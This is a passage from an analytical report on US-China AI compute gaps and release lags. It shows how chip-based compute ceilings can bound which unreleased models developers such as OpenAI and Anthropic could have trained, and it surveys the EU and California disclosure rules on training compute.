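| December 2026 (expected) | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (expected) | 141,000 |

Horinger's capacity in August was a little over 5% of the 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2. It is expected to reach 7% in December, which would explain the share that Epoch AI gave in November. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 27 months before Horinger is due to pass that level. China may have larger sites that analysts have not found, so the gap between the two countries' largest sites could be smaller.

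At 30% utilization, the August capacity could complete a run of Kimi K3's estimated size in 12 days if Huawei used every chip for it and nothing failed. A run of Grok 4's size would take eight months. The site also provides less compute per megawatt, about 480 H100e compared with 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200.

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei's output would be no more than 6% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the rate for all AI chips, it would have reached Huawei's 2026 level about three and a half years earlier.

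The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, which fast AI chips need and Chinese companies make only in small amounts. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 depend on memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 on newly smuggled memory, together a third of the year's total. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

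Past production also relied on foreign factories. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made almost three million chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many are left, so Huawei's recent output is a weak guide to what it can produce without them.

### Smuggled and rented chips

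Huawei's output is a poor guide to which chips Chinese developers train on. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them versions it had slowed down to comply with export controls. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips that year.

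Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of Nvidia's faster chips as well. These chips are a tiny share of the world's stock, but 50,000 smuggled H100s at 40% utilization could complete a training run of Kimi K3's size in about two weeks.

Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. In December 2025, US rules barred them from owning Nvidia's best chips but let them rent the same chips from cloud companies. A count of chips in China does not include this capacity. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China.

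Estimates of training compute handle these gaps better than chip counts. Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens gives the same estimate whether the developer used smuggled, rented or Chinese chips. Epoch AI's compute study therefore includes much of the hidden capacity, at least where developers disclose the size of their models. The study does not show how much compute they used for experiments.

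US policy could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. In December 2025, the US government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100. McGuire calculated that three million of them would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would also be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

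Some Chinese developers already train on domestic chips. Meituan reported that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim plausible, though outsiders cannot verify it, and estimates that the run took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and about 33 days. He thinks Nvidia's GB300 trains large models eight to ten times as fast as Huawei's current chips, so the H100e figures probably understate the gap for training.

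### What the compute gap means

The size of the lead matters for policy. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. A two-month lead would leave almost no room for a slowdown, while a 16-month lead would leave much more. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

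McGuire and others attribute the US lead to compute. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the only US advantage. On this view, the gap between the two countries' models is small because followers can copy, and it will grow as each new generation needs more compute than China can supply. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

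The compute gap affects more than the final training run. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. A developer with enough compute for one large run may still lack the chips to test new ideas or serve many customers, and benchmark scores do not show either weakness.

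Others think the near parity of Chinese models shows that compute matters less. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers learning to adapt their models to domestic chips. He says it "casts further doubt on the long-term sustainability of US technological supremacy in AI". He relies on the 3% difference on LiveBench, which is weak evidence for the reasons given above. Cunningham argues more modestly that export controls raise costs and increasingly shape how Chinese developers design their models, but may not stop them from building the models.

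The two views imply different changes in the lag. An efficiency gain of eightfold a year reconciles the compute gap of January 2025 with a seven-month lag. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, a 20-fold gap would mean a lag of about ten months by mid-2026. If compute mattered little, the lag would stay the same or shrink.

So far the evidence is mixed. UK AISI's estimate for cybersecurity has shrunk, CAISI's results of six and eight months are close to the earlier average, and Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models has grown by a month. The comparison over 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. These changes are too small to settle the question, although the lag on most tests is shorter than expected from the compute gap alone.

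The next year may provide a better test. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a US crackdown on distillation. That would be close to the ten months that the compute gap implies. But if chips and access to US models' output become scarcer at the same time, it will be hard to tell which lengthened the lag.

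## What compute can rule out about hidden models

Compute estimates are often too uncertain to rank developers, because the errors are larger than the gaps between them. But a chip count can still limit which models a developer could have trained. A developer cannot be hiding a model that its chips could not have trained, whether or not it has ever mentioned the model.

### The ceiling in December 2025

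The largest run that a developer could have carried out is

ceiling = chips × research share × share for one run × peak speed × utilization × time

For December 2025, suppose that:

- the developer uses half of its chips for research and training, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI did in 2025
- it gives a quarter of those chips to one run
- the run lasts 90 days
- utilization is 35%, toward the low end of the usual 30 to 50%

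OpenAI had an estimated 1,743,000 H100e, so one run would get about 218,000. The calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second, which is half the 8-bit speed behind the H100e figures, and assumes that the other chips also run at half speed with 16-bit numbers. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so the ceiling is

218,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP

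The same calculation for Anthropic's 1,190,000 H100e gives 4.0 × 10^26.

On these assumptions, OpenAI could not have been hiding a training run much larger than Grok 4's, which took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But it could have hidden one nine times as large as GPT-5's. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that ninefold gap equals 16 months of growth, much longer than any release lag on record.

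The ceiling also depends on when the model was finished. A 90-day run on December's chips would have ended in late March 2026. To finish a 90-day run by December 31, OpenAI would have had to start in early October, when it had about 70% as many chips, assuming its chip count grew steadily. The ceiling for a model that existed at the end of the year was therefore about 4 × 10^26.

OpenAI's compute ceiling is 1.5 times Anthropic's, which puts it about three months ahead at fivefold annual growth. Using the low end of OpenAI's chip estimate and the high end of Anthropic's puts OpenAI two months behind, while the reverse puts it seven months ahead. Both estimates are unlikely to be that wrong at once. If their errors are unrelated, the 90% interval runs from half a month behind to six months ahead.

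That gap may have closed since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If they use similar chips, their ceilings would be about equal.

### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time. A positive number in the last column means that OpenAI's ceiling is higher.

| Assumption changed | OpenAI (FLOP) | Anthropic (FLOP) | Gap in months |
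|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Both give a tenth of research chips to the run | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Both run for 180 days | 1.2 × 10^27 | 8.0 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Both reach 50% utilization | 8.4 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Both give all research chips to the run | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3 |
| Anthropic uses 60% of its chips for research | 5.9 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
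| Anthropic gives half of its research chips to the run | 5.9 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^26 | −2 |

A change that applies to both companies moves their ceilings but doesn't change the gap between them. If only one company doubles the share of chips it gives to a run, the gap moves by five months, which is more than the effect of the whole difference in chips. Managers can do this without buying anything, and outsiders would not see it.

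The weakest assumption is the share of a company's compute used for one run, and past runs have exceeded it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. If OpenAI's stock grew steadily, it had roughly 200,000 H100e in the middle of that year, so the run would have used 20 to 50% of them, compared with the 12.5% that the assumptions above allow. For xAI, the same assumptions give a ceiling of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, less than half the estimated compute of Grok 4, which xAI had released five months earlier.

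A quarter of the research chips is closer to the size of an ordinary large run. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra used about 250,000 H100e if the chips were GB200s, close to the 218,000 in the calculation.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both of which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The run in the calculation would have taken about 12% of OpenAI's research compute for 2025. But these percentages don't limit how large a hidden run could be, because the rest of the spending includes models that the companies never released.

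A firmer upper limit comes from assuming that a developer used every chip it had, which for OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. OpenAI has usually increased training compute 100-fold between generations of GPT, and a run 100 times the size of GPT-5's would have taken 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At 35% utilization, that run would have needed all of OpenAI's chips for four months, with none left to serve customers. An outsider could therefore be confident in December 2025 that OpenAI was not hiding a model a full generation beyond GPT-5 in scale.

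Compute ceilings are tighter for small developers. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute from July 2024 to June 2025. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that would buy 144 million chip-hours. Using all of them for one run at 35% utilization would give 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of Grok 4's estimated compute. Both the price and the utilization are at the favorable ends of Denain and Wu's ranges. Training with 8-bit numbers would raise the total by half, still well below Grok 4's. The spending figure excludes some equipment that Z.ai owned, but Denain and Wu think the company relied mainly on rented compute.

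Proposals for verifying AI treaties apply the same logic with better data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center operator adds up its verified chip use and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the unaccounted capacity is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has complied. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that counts as 10^25 FLOP may actually take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely attribute other chip use to these repeated calculations.

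### The secret behind o1

Every ceiling so far limits the size of a training run, but OpenAI's best-known secret was a training method, which it reportedly kept secret for about ten months before releasing o1. The method taught a model to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

OpenAI has not published how much compute o1's reasoning training took. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that of the companies that had built reasoning models by mid-2025, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. For its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training o1 and its relatives took 1 to 30% as much compute as their base models, presumably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Given Epoch's estimate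 of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o, o1's reasoning training would have taken between 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training does, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. At 10% utilization, which is within Denain and Wu's range, a 90-day run would have needed between 130 and 19,500 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and its research chips could easily have handled even the largest of these runs.

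A compute ceiling therefore could not have revealed o1, and an exact count of OpenAI's chips would not have helped much. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's 2023 power figure as accurate to within 50 MW. That margin equals about 26,000 H100e, more than the highest estimate of what o1 needed. o1's base model, GPT-4o, was no clue either, since OpenAI released it in May 2024.

The secret was still valuable. If reasoning methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, as Epoch AI estimates, a company that had them to itself gained a tenfold advantage in effective compute. At 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, that advantage equals about ten months of growth, more than three times the December 2025 gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's ceilings.

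We therefore have to guess at secret methods to get from a ceiling on FLOP to a ceiling on capability. Chip counts can't rule out that OpenAI had found another tenfold saving in compute by December 2025, in which case a run at its ceiling of 5.9 × 10^26 FLOP could have matched a run of 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP with public methods.

It is uncertain how often this happens. As another example, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" rules for the best balance between a model's size and its training data before Google DeepMind published them. They suspect that companies have fewer such secrets now, partly because open-weight models are not far behind. They also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew how to train reasoning models, so a company may not know how large its own lead is.

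A developer may also disclose a model it has not released. Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI had a model with gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months. Outsiders knew about the model because OpenAI had announced the result.

### Combining the measures

Release dates and compute can both be wrong, but for different reasons, so comparing them is more informative than choosing one. For developers A and B, the comparison takes four steps:

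1. Work out A's lead from release dates. If small differences in score change the answer, keep a range.
2. Add the difference in release lags, A's minus B's. If both lags are between zero and two months, this widens the range by two months in each direction.
3. Convert the ratio of the two developers' compute into months, using the intervals for both estimates.
4. Compare the ranges, then look for dated evidence of unreleased models.

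The table does this for OpenAI's lead over four rivals at the end of 2025, using total chip stocks and fivefold growth a year. The compute ranges pair opposite ends of the 90% intervals, so they are wider than 90% intervals. Negative numbers mean the rival leads.

| Rival | Release-based lead, with lags (months) | Lead from compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | −1 to 3 | −5 to 6 |
| Anthropic | −1 to 7 | −2 to 7 |
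| xAI | 3 to 11 | 4 to 10 |
| Meta | 14 to 18 | −2 to 10 |

The ranges from compute and release dates agree for Google, Anthropic and xAI, so compute gives no reason to doubt the estimates from release dates. For Google, this is weak support, because an 11-month range would agree with almost anything. The overlap between the ranges is not a more precise estimate, because the compute range leaves out differences in efficiency. Both measures would also have missed o1.

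The lead over Meta, measured by release dates, is longer than compute can explain. Meta may have used its chips badly, used them for something else, or had a better model that it had not released. Behemoth's weak results favor the first explanation, but we would need to know when Meta finished training Muse Spark to rule out a better unreleased model.

The lead estimated from compute is sometimes longer than the lag between released models. For the United States and China, the compute lead was about 16 months, while the lag in released models averaged 7 months. The follower may be using its compute more efficiently, helped by catch-up efficiency, or the leader may have a better model in reserve. The gap between the leader's ceiling and its largest known run shows how much room it has for a hidden model. In December 2025, OpenAI's ceiling allowed a run nine times the size of GPT-5's, so it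 could not rule out a hidden model.

Enough spare compute to train a hidden model is not evidence that one exists. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considers it likely that the largest models of any period will be publicly known, though some time after training. An unusually efficient follower is the safer first guess unless there is some sign of a withheld model, such as a system card, a tester's report or an announced delay.

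The leader by release dates can also differ from the leader by compute. In August 2026, Anthropic led by release dates and OpenAI by compute. Anthropic could have been ahead because of better methods, or OpenAI could have had a stronger unreleased model. The reported delay of Astra suggested the second, so an analyst who followed all four steps would have doubted Anthropic's lead a month before Astra came out. Without that report, the analyst should have concluded that the order was unknown.

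### Which disclosures would narrow the ranges

The most helpful facts about each model would be when training ended, how many FLOP it took, and when staff began using the model. Knowing the end date would remove the need to allow for release lags. A compute figure given to two significant figures would have an error of at most 5%, equal to less than two weeks of growth, while the error in a "Speculative" estimate is equal to 26 months. Dates of internal use would reveal models that are never released to the public.

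European rules cover training compute most fully. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. It should therefore include o1's reasoning training, which many estimates based on pre-training would miss.

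Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to documenting each model when they place it on the European market. On the code's *Model Documentation Form*, they report training compute to at least two significant figures and the length of training in days. Only the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request these figures. National authorities get the length of training as a range, such as one to three months, and the compute to the nearest power of ten. That rounding leaves an uncertainty equal to about 17 months of growth in training compute. Companies that build products on the model get neither figure.

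The form has fields for release dates but not for the date training ended. The public doesn't receive any of the compute data, because officials must keep the information confidential and the code's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages companies to consider publishing it.

A notice before training would be more useful for finding hidden models. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, which would be months before a release, though outsiders would still have to wait for the company to announce the model.

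The EU AI Act may not apply to a model that a company only uses itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question. He argues that the Act covers internal use, since its definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". But he accepts an exception for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exception might cover a model used only to help build its successor, which is the kind of model a company has most reason to hide.

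California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The confidential summaries that developers submit each quarter could alert state officials to an unreleased model, but the summaries cover risk rather than compute.

Regulators also have few ways to check what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing rules gives them an independent technical way to verify a compute figure or to confirm that a company has disclosed every relevant run. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the compute calculated from parameters and tokens with the compute calculated from chips and time, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters.

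In 2026, leading US developers pledged to admit outside evaluators, who could learn directly when models were trained and used internally. This would narrow the public's range of estimates only if the companies let the evaluators publish those dates.
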